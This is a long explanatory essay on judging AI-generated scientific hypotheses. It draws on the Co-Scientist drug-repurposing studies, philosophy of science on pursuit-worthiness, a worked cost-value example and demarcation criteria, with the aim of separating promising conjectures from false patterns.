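# Telling fruitful speculation from false patterns in hypotheses proposed by AI

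## What is the difference between a bold conjecture and an imagined pattern?

A scientific hypothesis is a claim proposed for investigation before anyone knows whether it is true. AI systems now produce many hypotheses, and can do so faster than laboratories can test them. Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text. Some of their hypotheses are good conjectures, while others describe a connection that does not exist, and it can be hard to tell which is which just by reading them.

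Two AI-generated hypotheses about liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver, rested on similar reasoning, but only one passed a laboratory test. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Google's Co-Scientist system for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes in the disease. These are chemical edits to DNA, or to the proteins that package it, that make genes more or less active. The system proposed three drug targets. One was the histone deacetylases, a family of enzymes that strip acetyl groups from the packaging proteins and so pack the DNA more tightly. Another was DNMT1, an enzyme that changes the pattern of methyl groups on the DNA itself. The argument for both was that these edits may help turn liver cells into scar-producing cells, so a drug that blocks the enzyme ought to reduce scarring.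 The team tested both ideas on organoids, miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks the deacetylases, prevented fibrosis without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug did not reduce fibrosis and was too toxic to develop further.

A knowledgeable reader probably would not have predicted this result. Gary Peltz, who co-wrote the study, picked two more targets from the literature for comparison. Drugs against one of them, EZH2, had already reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but neither pick worked in the organoids. Vorinostat also had a few earlier rodent results, so anyone comparing it with EZH2 in advance would have found animal evidence for both. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) considers which level of claim Co-Scientist's laboratory results support. Here they support a limited one, that vorinostat works in organoids that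 contain no immune cells, and it is still unknown whether the drug would help a patient.

### Apophenia

Seeing a meaningful pattern where there is none is usually called apophenia. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia, defining it as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. In Conrad's model, which *Do delusions have and give meaning?* summarises, the patient first goes through a period of suspense, like an actor about to go on stage. Then the delusional meaning arrives as a revelation and brings relief.

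Psychologists have since widened the term to cover healthy people. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a paper on dopamine and personality, defines apophenia as the tendency to perceive meaningful patterns and causal connections where none exist. *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (2020) narrows this to a tendency to report a signal when there is only noise, which an experimenter can measure. This definition can also apply to a language model, because it does not require deciding whether the model feels anything.

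Conrad's word "unmotivated" refers to a fault in the relation between a claim and its evidence. Suppose a man becomes convinced, from the number plates of passing cars, that his business partner is stealing from him, and the partner really is stealing. His belief is true, but the message in the plates is still imaginary, because the same cars would have driven past if the partner had been honest. By contrast, the DNMT1 proposal was wrong, at least in these organoids, but it was sensible to test because it started from a known enzyme and a believable mechanism. *Finding order within the disorder* quotes a related point from Karl Jaspers, another psychiatrist, who rejected as superficial and incorrect the idea that a delusion is simply a mistaken belief that the patient holds firmly and nobody can correct.

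A hypothesis that fails a test is not necessarily a product of apophenia, and one that passes may still be, because a system that produces enough unsupported guesses will occasionally be right.

### Pursuit and acceptance

A bold conjecture also goes beyond its evidence, so the definition is harder to apply than it looks. Philosophers of science deal with this by distinguishing between accepting an idea, which means treating it as established, and pursuing it, which means spending effort investigating it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes this distinction from Larry Laudan and borrows a description of pursuit from Peter Achinstein, which includes stating a hypothesis precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Pursuit in this sense does not require believing the hypothesis, or even thinking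 it probable. For example, physicists explore the Ising model of magnetism even though they know it grossly distorts real magnets.

Duerr and Fischer count analogies, similarities and rules of thumb as legitimate reasons for working on a theory, though they are poor reasons for accepting one. Often there is no evidence yet, and part of the work is finding out what a good test would be. Researchers can also pursue rival ideas at the same time, but they have to choose between them if their field is to accept one account.

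On this view, a bold conjecture can be entirely reasonable if it is proposed only as worth pursuing and there are good enough grounds to pursue it. An imagined pattern can go wrong in two ways. Someone may present it as established when nobody has tested it, or the grounds for working on it may be imaginary, for example because the analogy does not hold or the correlation that prompted the idea is noise. The second fault is harder to catch because the grounds for an untested idea are normally weak, and a reader has to tell weak grounds from absent ones.

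In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, explains this as the difference between how theories actually develop and their rational reconstruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the idea to the nineteenth century, when writers on science began separating the generation of new knowledge from its validation. Reichenbach and others left the study of discovery to psychology. Taken strictly, the distinction means that a hypothesis should be judged only on its evidence, whether it came from a dream, a professor or a language model. According to Schickore, in *Genres of justification*, philosophers have never agreed on whether the distinction is helpful or harmful.

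There is little evidence by which to judge an untested AI proposal, but someone still has to decide whether to run the experiment. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, therefore distinguish generation, pursuit and acceptance, and suggest that AI's effect may be deepest, and least examined, in pursuit, the stage where this decision is made. They quote the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who complained of hypotheses arriving in "an overwhelming flood" while each one was costly to verify. The decision has to weigh what an idea might teach against the cost of testing it, and here the idea's origin becomes informative again. If one source's hypotheses have held up one time in three and another's one time in a hundred, that is a reason to start with the first source, even though it proves nothing about any single hypothesis.

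### How AI systems produce hypotheses

The simplest way to generate a hypothesis with AI is to prompt a language model. A researcher describes a problem, perhaps adds some papers or data, and asks for explanations that an experiment could test. The model writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. If the researcher asks again, the model may give a different hypothesis. Nothing in this procedure checks the answer against the world, and the model can fluently describe a mechanism whether or not it is real.

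Another method links ideas across papers that nobody has read together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the classic case, from 1986. Don Swanson connected research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome (a circulation disorder), and arrived at a link between fish oil and the syndrome that no publication had made. Programs can now do something similar with a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are concepts and the lines are known connections between them. A missing line is a candidate hypothesis. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) notes that some idea-generating systems also use the missing line as their measure of novelty. But a line can be missing either because nobody has looked for a connection or because there is none, and the graph is the same in both cases.

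Other programs search data for formulas. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues described in 1987, looked for laws in tables of numbers by trying simple combinations of the measured quantities. If the ratio or product of two quantities stayed constant, the program had a candidate law. BACON rediscovered forms of several famous laws this way. Its successors search far larger spaces of equations, which gives them more chances to find both real laws and formulas that fit by accident.

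The most elaborate systems combine several copies of a language model, called agents, each with a different job. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Co-Scientist, which was used in the liver study. A scientist types in a research goal, and a generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among scientists. A reflection agent criticises the drafts. A ranking agent compares hypotheses with one another in a tournament, where each gains or loses points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. An evolution agent rewrites hypotheses to improve them, another agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses, and the cycle repeats. Scientists can add comments or ideas at any point, and in the liver study experts chose which of the top-ranked hypotheses to take further.

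Gottweis and colleagues ran this loop on 203 research goals and found that the ratings kept rising as the system spent more time computing. Since the system rates its own hypotheses, this shows that it gets better at producing hypotheses it rates highly, not that more of them are true. Their tests of individual components are more informative, because they found that the system stopped producing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible when the reflection agent could search outside sources.

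### Two ways to go wrong

A reviewer of such proposals can make two mistakes, spending money on a false one or throwing away a true one. Being stricter reduces the first mistake and tends to increase the second. In an invented example, ten proposals in a hundred are true, and the reviewer scores all hundred with moderate skill. A low pass mark might let through nine true proposals and 45 false ones, while a high pass mark might let through five true ones and nine false ones. The higher mark saves the laboratory 36 useless experiments but loses four discoveries. Moving the pass mark can only exchange one mistake for the other. To reduce both, the reviewer needs a better score, based on something that true proposals have more often than false ones.

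People may show a similar link between invention and false alarms. Rominger, Papousek and colleagues found in *Creative, yet not unique?* that more creative people also saw more meanings in random arrangements. But people who readily see patterns are not necessarily better at detecting real ones. In *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives*, people who scored higher on openness to experience made more false-positive errors, but openness was not associated with how often they missed something real.

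The two mistakes also differ in visibility, because a failed experiment shows up in somebody's budget, while a good idea that nobody tests usually leaves no trace. In one part of the Co-Scientist work, cancer specialists received 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs and chose five for laboratory testing. Three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. We can't tell from this experiment how many of the other 25 would have done the same.

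Researchers can reject a good idea because they chose the wrong test. In another round, the team tried a compound called KIRA6. In one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, 10 nanomolar halved cell growth, compared with 180 nanomolar in a non-cancerous control line. But another leukaemia line, MOLM-13, required 1,750 nanomolar, so the compound inhibited the control cells more strongly than these cancer cells. The paper reports that two other candidates, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had limited effect on MOLM-13 cells. If the team had tested KIRA6 on that line alone, it would have seemed unpromising too.

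### Where a difference might show

A feature that improves the score could lie in four places. The text itself would be the most convenient, because anyone can inspect its fluency, confidence, citations and treatment of objections without knowing the field. But these are what a language model is best at producing, and in the liver study the successful and unsuccessful proposals came in the same answer.

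Whatever its wording, a claim can be vague or specific, and it can fit established knowledge or require much of it to be wrong. It may also make a prediction that would come out differently if a rival explanation were true. Both liver proposals did reasonably well on these points. Each named an enzyme that a drug could block and an effect that the team could measure, which is a good reason to test both but doesn't help in choosing between them. Experts may also respond to something in a claim that they cannot put into words. Krenn and Champion report that more than a hundred research group leaders of the Max Planck Society helped rate how interesting over four thousand AI-generated ideas were, and that nobody can yet explain from the ratings what makes an idea interesting.

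It also matters how the claim was produced, including how many candidates the system discarded, who chose this one, and whether anything other than the model's own opinion checked it. None of this is visible in the hypothesis, so a reader depends on records, which are often incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them for research in computing. Of these, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that an idea was new. The novelty figure is less reliable because the people who coded the papers agreed less often about it.

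The last thing to check is how the claim fares in tests and how its defenders respond to failures. The full evidence arrives only after the money has been spent, but some is available earlier. A small preliminary experiment may be affordable, and anyone can ask a proponent beforehand which result would count against the idea. The DNMT1 hypothesis failed with one drug in one kind of organoid. A defender could blame the drug, the dose or the missing immune cells, and might be right. But if every further failure brought a new excuse and no new prediction, there would be more reason to suspect an imagined pattern.

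## What makes an idea worth pursuing before anyone knows whether it is true?

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to choose among them before any results are in. Philosophers of science discuss this choice in terms of pursuit-worthiness, which is how much an idea deserves investigation given what people might learn from it and the resources the work would take. A false idea can be well worth pursuing, but a laboratory wants to avoid ideas that only seem promising. Its success will depend on how well anyone can judge an idea's promise from a proposal.

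### Peirce's economy of research

C. S. Peirce treated the choice of which ideas to pursue as a problem in economics. His "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" came out in 1879, less than a decade after economists began comparing the benefit of each further unit of effort with its cost, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013). Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes the Note as a model for selecting research projects and thinks it has a claim to be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

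Peirce's reasoning, which he also set out in *Economy of Research*, starts from the diminishing returns of knowledge. As we learn more about a subject, and more precisely, each improvement is worth less than the one before and takes more effort. Beyond some point further study is not worth the effort, and some subjects are not worth starting at all. Someone considering several studies should start with the most rewarding and continue until another hour on it would bring no more than the first hour on the next study. Both then deserve attention, until a third becomes equally rewarding.

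In choosing which hypothesis to test first, Peirce gave little weight to how likely each one seemed. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he advised trying a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one looks a good deal less likely. He thought that most judgements of likelihood were subjective. In *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results*, he described a likely hypothesis as one that agrees with our preconceived ideas, which may be wrong, and recommended starting with whichever hypothesis would be easiest to refute if it were false. He preferred simple hypotheses for a similar reason. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (c. 1901), he wrote that their consequences are easy to work out, so they take less work to eliminate.

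For Peirce, taking up a hypothesis meant only adding it to a "docket of cases to be tried", but he made an exception for extreme cases. If a man claimed to be able to turn lead into gold, Peirce would have replied that he had no time to make gold, because the evidence against the claim is so strong that even a short test wouldn't be worthwhile.

This is good advice for anyone with many AI-generated hypotheses and a fast test. It is less helpful when every test is slow, because likelihood then has to count for more in choosing what to test. It also depends on a hope, which Peirce acknowledged, that the reasoner's mind has enough affinity with nature for guessing to be worthwhile. He wanted each hypothesis to be as close as possible to an even bet. In modern terms, a yes-or-no test of an even bet yields one bit of information on average, while a test of a hypothesis with one chance in a hundred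 yields about 0.08 bits. When a source's guesses are that poor, it may be better to test something many of them share. The two epigenetic proposals in the liver study, for example, shared an assumption about how scar-producing cells arise, so an experiment on that assumption would have provided evidence about both.

### From track record to promise

Many ideas need years of work before a decisive test is possible. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan proposed a rule for deciding which of these to pursue. He applied it to research traditions, which are large families of theories that share assumptions and methods. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, the rule is that it is rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals, where progress means getting better at solving problems over time. This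 gives a young theory a chance against an established one, because the young theory may be improving quickly even though it has achieved little so far.

General relativity is a difficult case for Laudan's rule, which favors pursuing theories with a high rate of progress. Duerr and Fischer point out that work on the theory flourished from 1915 until the late 1920s, stagnated for about three decades, and revived in the 1950s. If a high rate of progress were necessary, physicists in the 1940s should have left the theory alone. But progress may have been slow simply because few people were working on it. The rule is even harder to apply to a hypothesis that a language model has just written, because the hypothesis has no rate of progress yet.

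*How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) quotes a passage from 1976, a year before Laudan's book, in which Ernan McMullin asked whether an idea is likely to lead to interesting extensions, whether it might handle the field's outstanding problems, and whether it could unify areas that had seemed separate. Philosophers call this quality fertility. Most of them now use the word for a theory's success in predicting new phenomena, as *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* explains. McMullin used it more broadly, calling a theory fertile if its own resources suggest how to modify it when new findings come in. In either sense, people can observe fertility only after they have worked on a theory for a while, so until then they have to forecast it.

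Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, complained that philosophers had said little about how to judge a theory's promise, although scientists appeal to it all the time. Duerr and Fischer summarise Whitt's own indices as empirical fertility and conceptual viability. Whitt's earlier *Theory Pursuit* gives an example of scientists pursuing a promising theory they did not believe. For most of the nineteenth century, many chemists built their research on John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting that it was true.

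Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, propose a more structured test called potential coherence. They ask whether an idea could become consistent, whether its parts could support one another through many inferences, and whether it could explain things. They also require a "programmatic character", which Šešelja (2025) defines as belonging to a framework that lets research continue despite problems and work systematically towards solving them. Her example is Alfred Wegener's programme on continental drift, which was novelty-driven research of the kind that typically carries high risk and high potential gain.

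The programmatic requirement helps separate fruitful ideas from imagined patterns. When the DNMT1 drug failed in the liver organoids, researchers who still liked the idea had obvious next steps, such as trying a less toxic drug or adding immune cells. The man who reads messages about his business partner in number plates can collect more plates, but he has no account of how they come to carry a message, so he cannot work out what to correct when one misleads him. Still, a language model can easily add a list of next steps to any hypothesis, so a reader has to judge whether the steps follow from the idea.

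### Weighing value against cost

Rune Nyrup put these forecasts into a form that allows calculation. In *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* (2014), Nyrup argued that the explanatory appeal of a hypothesis is first a reason to investigate it and only later, if at all, a reason to accept it. This avoids the difficult question of why better explanations should be more likely to be true. An explanation can be worth some effort even if it is probably false, as long as scientists would learn a great deal if it were true.

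On Nyrup's model an investigation can end in three ways. The researchers accept the idea, reject it, or remain agnostic because the evidence settles nothing. Each ending has some epistemic value, meaning what the researchers gain in knowledge or understanding, and some probability of occurring if they go ahead. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives the expected epistemic value. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues extend the model by subtracting the expected practical cost, which includes time, labour, money and equipment:

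pursuit-worthiness = expected epistemic value − expected practical cost

expected epistemic value = Pr(accept) × value(accept) + Pr(reject) × value(reject) + Pr(agnostic) × value(agnostic)

They calculate expected cost in the same way, because it may cost more or less to reach a rejection than an acceptance. For simplicity, the invented example in the table gives each idea a single cost whatever the outcome. Value and cost are in the same arbitrary units.

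| Idea | Chance of acceptance, rejection, agnosticism | Value of each outcome | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe idea | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 10, 2, 0 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Bold idea, as first estimated | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 200, 1, 0 | 8 | 2.85 |
| Bold idea, with its real chances | 0.01, 0.89, 0.10 | 200, 1, 0 | 8 | −5.11 |
| Bold idea, with its real chances and a cheap test | 0.01, 0.89, 0.10 | 200, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.89 |

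The safe idea has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 plus 0.3 × 2, or 6.6, and subtracting the cost of 4 leaves a score of 2.6. The bold idea will most likely fail, but success would be worth so much that the idea scores slightly higher, at 2.85. Suppose, though, that the researchers were too optimistic and the bold idea's chance of acceptance is one in a hundred. Its score then drops to −5.11, and they would do better not to pursue it.

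Their error was only four percentage points. The same error about the safe idea, putting its chance at 0.56 instead of 0.60, would lower its score by only 0.32. Bold ideas are sensitive to small errors because nearly all of their expected value comes from one unlikely outcome. At a cost of 8, this bold idea is worth pursuing only if its chance of acceptance is above about 3.6%. A reader of a well-written proposal probably can't tell a chance of one in twenty, which would justify pursuing the idea, from one in a hundred, which would not.

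Cutting the cost to 1 makes the estimate much less important, because the idea is then worth testing if it has more than about one chance in two thousand. The calculation illustrates Peirce's advice and also shows that AI has to make testing easier if it is to make wild ideas practical to pursue. Writing hypotheses quickly doesn't do this. In the liver study, people had to do the organoid experiments in a laboratory however quickly Co-Scientist had produced its answer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can reduce the work of testing. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues note that it gives in seconds a prediction that might take weeks or months to obtain by experiment or simulation. Even a fairly poor prediction can help researchers avoid dead ends.

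A laboratory can also lower the expected cost by doing the experiments in a sensible order. Suppose a quick first experiment would usually refute the bold idea if it is false, so that rejection costs 1, while agnosticism still costs 8 and acceptance, which needs thorough confirmation, costs 40. Given the real chances, the expected cost is only 2.09 and the idea's score is 0.80. The expensive confirmation is rarely needed, because the first experiment rules out most false ideas.

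Researchers can also protect against misjudged plausibility by choosing tests that will be informative even if the idea fails. Duerr and Fischer describe physicists' "no-lose theorems", arguments that a project will be worthwhile whatever it finds. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it confirmed the Higgs boson or excluded it, because excluding it would have upset a central theory of physics. If rejecting the bold idea were worth 10 instead of 1, its score at the original cost would be 2.9 even with one chance in a hundred. But this is hard to achieve with arbitrary guesses, since ruling out one of ten thousand possible drug combinations still leaves 9,999 others.

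The simple subtraction can mislead when the budget is fixed. With 8 units, a laboratory could test the bold idea as first estimated and expect a net gain of 2.85, or test two safe ideas and expect 5.2. If the cheap test were available, it could try eight separate bold ideas and expect 15.12, even at their real chances. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues make a similar point with a hundred hypotheses, one of which is the most valuable. If a new method makes the other 99 much cheaper to investigate, it may be reasonable to work on those first.

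The model gives accepting an idea the same value whether the idea is true or false. This simplification matters a great deal for false patterns, because accepting them does harm. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues mention that the model could value the two cases separately. Suppose one of a hundred bold ideas is true, and a quick test passes it along with five false ones. If accepting a true idea gains 200 and accepting a false one loses 50, the five mistakes lose 250, more than the discovery gains. A quick test therefore helps only if it rarely passes false ideas, or if a stricter test follows before anyone accepts the result.

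### Which virtues can a reader see?

Duerr and Fischer suggest estimating the values and probabilities by judgement, based on an idea's theoretical virtues. They call this the virtue-economic account of pursuit-worthiness. Their list of virtues, which largely follows Thomas Kuhn's, includes fit with the evidence, explanatory power, ability to connect separate phenomena, internal consistency, coherence with the rest of knowledge, simplicity and fertility. An idea also gets credit for virtues it would plausibly gain with further work.

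Some virtues also reduce the effort an idea requires, since a simple idea is easier to work with, and one that resembles a solved problem lets researchers reuse the methods that solved it. Duerr and Fischer count only mental effort. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think it is a mistake to leave out money, time and materials, and for laboratory science they are surely right, because a drug hypothesis that takes a minute to understand may take a year to test.

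Duerr and Fischer do not give the virtues fixed weights. Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but Einstein thought it clashed with the rest of physics and lacked internal coherence, and Bohr disagreed. To keep such judgements from being arbitrary, Duerr and Fischer ask evaluators to adjust their weights, their examples of admirable science and their general views about how science works until all three fit together. Someone who says that simplicity hardly matters, but whose favourite theories are all admired for their simplicity, would need to reconsider either the weight or the favourites. Duerr and Fischer accept that competent and impartial evaluators may still disagree after doing this.

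Some of these virtues are easier to judge from a written proposal than others. Internal consistency is the easiest, because any contradiction is in the text. Simplicity can also be judged from the text, but the result depends on what the reader counts. Copernicus's model explained the general motions of the planets more simply than the Earth-centred model, but quantitative predictions were about equally difficult with both. To judge coherence with existing knowledge, the reader has to know the field or search its literature. A specialist can often tell whether a proposal is testable if it names something to change and something to measure. All the liver proposals had these virtues, including the one that failed.

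Explanatory power and unification are more likely to mislead. Duerr and Fischer give the example of common origin inferences, Michel Janssen's term for hypotheses that trace a set of striking coincidences to a single source. Darwin explained similarities among living things by common ancestry, and Einstein explained a series of oddities in nineteenth-century physics by the structure of space and time. Duerr and Fischer argue that the prospect of such an explanation justified pursuing both ideas. But someone experiencing apophenia also reasons from several things that seem to go together to one hidden cause. To tell the two apart, a reader has to find out whether the coincidences are real and whether they would be just as common without the supposed cause, and proposals seldom include that information.

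At this stage, most of an idea's fertility and all of its fit with evidence that nobody has collected yet are only hoped for. The virtue-economic account is therefore a sensible guide to what an expert should think about, but the expert still has to estimate how likely the hoped-for virtues are to appear. That estimate can't come from how much the idea would explain and unify if it were true, because an imagined pattern might do so too.

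Eamon Duede argues that a deep learning model's success on data it was not trained on can be enough to justify following up its outputs. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues agree in part, but warn that a model can do well on such data by exploiting shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Scientists therefore also compare AlphaFold's predictions with what they know about proteins. A free-form hypothesis from a language model usually has no such test score. The nearest substitute is a record of how the same system's earlier hypotheses turned out, if one exists.

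### Can there be general criteria at all?

The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can state even minimal criteria for pursuit. Shaw's 2022 challenge is inspired by Paul Feyerabend, who defended the pursuit of theories that most scientists had rejected. Ruling an idea out in advance requires predicting that further work on it would be fruitless, but the value of that work depends on instruments, evidence and neighbouring theories that may not exist yet. Even a requirement of consistency would have counted against Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which used classical mechanics for the orbits of electrons while ignoring the classical rule that orbiting electrons must radiate energy. Shaw allows that criteria may make research more efficient in some contexts, and tries to identify those contexts.

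Curtis-Trudel and colleagues reply that they do not need minimal criteria. They regard plausibility, fertility and low cost as defeasible reasons, which count in favour of an idea but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. On this view, the inconsistency in Bohr's model was a real drawback, but the model's success with the hydrogen spectrum was a good enough reason to carry on. A funder with money for five projects out of fifty can use such reasons to rank them without declaring the other 45 worthless.

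The reply answers the demand for strict rules, since a laboratory that has to choose today needs only a ranking. It is less effective against Shaw's worry about prediction. If nobody can foresee what research will find, the model's probabilities are rough guesses, and the worked example shows how much a rough guess can matter for a bold idea. Shaw's argument is therefore strongest where the possible gain is large and the idea has few precedents, and weaker in settings such as drug repurposing, where researchers test many similar hypotheses and can learn how often such hypotheses succeed.

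One practical response to this uncertainty is to spread the risk. Duerr and Fischer discuss the philosopher Hasok Chang, who wants science to cultivate many lines of research at once and has been asked how to exclude the bad ones. Chang answers that pluralism concerns how many lines to pursue, and that which ones to pursue is a separate question. Duerr and Fischer offer their account as a way to choose, either by accepting every idea that scores above some threshold or by ranking the ideas. Given how uncertain the scores are, it seems reasonable to include a few ideas that score badly but would take few resources to try. But when AI systems propose thousands of ideas, scientists can't pursue them all.

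### How AI can make an idea look better than it is

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "pursuit risks", which arise when people overestimate how worthwhile an idea is to pursue. A team can lose a year to such an idea even while remaining agnostic about whether it is true. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues give the example of AI research, where developers of language models put great effort into raising benchmark scores even when it is uncertain whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about.

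One pursuit risk is spurious plausibility, where an AI system makes an idea seem more likely or better supported than it is. AlphaFold sometimes predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has no fixed shape. A biologist who trusts the prediction may design experiments around a structure that does not exist. Such errors can come from gaps in the training data or from a change in the kind of case the system handles. The mistaken 0.05 in the worked example is an error of this kind, and the damage was large because the idea was bold and the test was expensive.

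Illusory fertility means overestimating how much an idea would lead to. If success with the bold idea were worth 50 rather than 200, its score would be −4.65 even at the original 5% chance, almost as bad as when its plausibility is misjudged. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call this risk more speculative because systems that generate research ideas are new, but they cite some early evidence. Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from language models and from human experts, and found the models' ideas less fruitful. This error may be harder to catch than spurious plausibility, because a failed experiment can show that an idea was wrong, while researchers may need years to notice that a correct idea leads nowhere.

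The remaining risk is the so-called efficiency trap, in which people may pursue a poor idea simply because an AI system makes it quick and easy. This risk may grow as machines choose more of the research topics, a development that *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) examines. A low price per test can also hide how much of people's time the results take up. Even if a simulation costs almost nothing, a chemist who has to spend an hour on each promising result will need half a working year to get through a thousand of them.

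AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining how the protein folds into it, and some structural biologists have called for more work on the folding process. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that if the field neglects that work because prediction is so convenient, later researchers may have fewer theoretical tools and find it difficult to recover what was lost.

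## Can the criteria that separate science from pseudoscience sort single hypotheses?

Philosophers have tried for about a century to state what separates science from pseudoscience, a problem they call demarcation. In *Why the Demarcation Problem Matters*, Pigliucci and Boudry roughly define a pseudoscience as something that falls far short of the standards of science while its advocates present it as scientific. A more exact rule might let a laboratory discard the worst AI-generated hypotheses without estimating the value and cost of each one. But philosophers designed most of their rules for theories such as astrology, which have a history and a following that a new AI-generated hypothesis lacks.

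### Popper's falsifiability

Karl Popper began working on the problem in Vienna in 1919. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled being struck by how easily the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory explained everything. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save it. Adler's theory attributed both acts to feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that they did not. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it.

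This rule is attractive for sorting AI output because anyone can apply it to a single sentence. The claim that vorinostat reduces scarring in liver organoids passes, and so does the claim about DNMT1, which turned out to be wrong. "There is a compound that reverses liver fibrosis" fails because, however many compounds a laboratory tries without success, the next one might work. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, objected that the rule leaves the scientific status of many respectable claims in doubt, including the claim that atoms exist.

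Laudan's more serious objection was that the rule lets in too much. Flat-Earthers, astrologers and builders of perpetual motion machines all count as scientific if they can name an observation that would change their minds. Popper had complained that astrologers made their prophecies too vague to fail, but some astrological claims are specific enough to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), researchers have tested and thoroughly refuted them. Laudan added that a claim's testability is no guide to whether it deserves belief. The man who concluded from number plates that his business partner was stealing holds a falsifiable belief, since an audit could refute it. His mistake was to treat the plates as evidence, and falsifiability doesn't address that because it concerns only what a claim rules out.

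Popper knew about the problem with astrology and answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation. This is reasonable, but it moves the test from the content of a theory to the behaviour of its supporters. Lakatos (1973) pointed out in *Science and Pseudoscience* that such a rule separates scientific methods from unscientific ones, and the same proposition can end up on either side.

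### Programmes and communities

Imre Lakatos thought Popper had also underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it could not properly explain the motion of the Moon, and physicists kept it anyway. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, they checked their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or proposed an undiscovered planet. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme has a core of ideas that its supporters protect, a belt of surrounding assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong, and a set of methods for solving problems. Each adjustment produces a new theory, so the programme generates a series of theories.

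Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, defined progress for such a series of theories. Each theory must keep the unrefuted content of its predecessor. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory also predicts some novel fact, meaning one that was improbable or even impossible given earlier knowledge. It is *empirically progressive* if observation then confirms some of these predictions. A series that is progressive in both ways is progressive overall, and any other is degenerating. Lakatos rejected a series as pseudoscientific if it was not at least theoretically progressive.

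The return of Halley's comet counted as a novel fact because Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, predicted it 72 years ahead, when the best-known theory was that comets were signs of God's anger. Another white swan would not be a novel fact for someone who already believes that all swans are white. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction afterwards without successfully predicting anything new.

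Lakatos said that calling a single theory scientific was "a category mistake", but in a footnote he allowed the word for a theory that improves on its predecessor. A laboratory can therefore ask what a new hypothesis predicts that the existing account does not. Lakatos thought logical analysis could answer this at once, but he warned that finding out by experiment whether any of the extra predictions are true might take indefinitely long. Unfortunately, the first check is also the easier one for a language model's hypothesis to pass, because anyone can ask the model to add a surprising prediction.

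In 1990 Daniel Rothbart separated the standards for testing a theory from the standards for deciding whether to test it at all, and the latter are closer to what a laboratory needs. To be worth testing, a theory should account for whatever its rival explains and have testable implications that conflict with the rival's. This is stricter than falsifiability because the theory must predict a different result from its rival. A laboratory can also apply this standard to a single hypothesis as soon as it is written. But a groundless guess can meet it too, so the standard identifies proposals that an experiment could decide, without showing which of them are likely to succeed.

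Under Paul Thagard's 1978 criterion, which Monton (2013) quotes in full in *Pseudoscience*, a theory is pseudoscientific if it has progressed less than its rivals over a long period and faces many unsolved problems, while its community makes little attempt to solve them, shows no concern for comparing the theory with others, and considers results selectively. No new AI hypothesis could meet this description, however bad it was, because it has not existed long enough to fall behind its rivals and has no community whose conduct could be judged.

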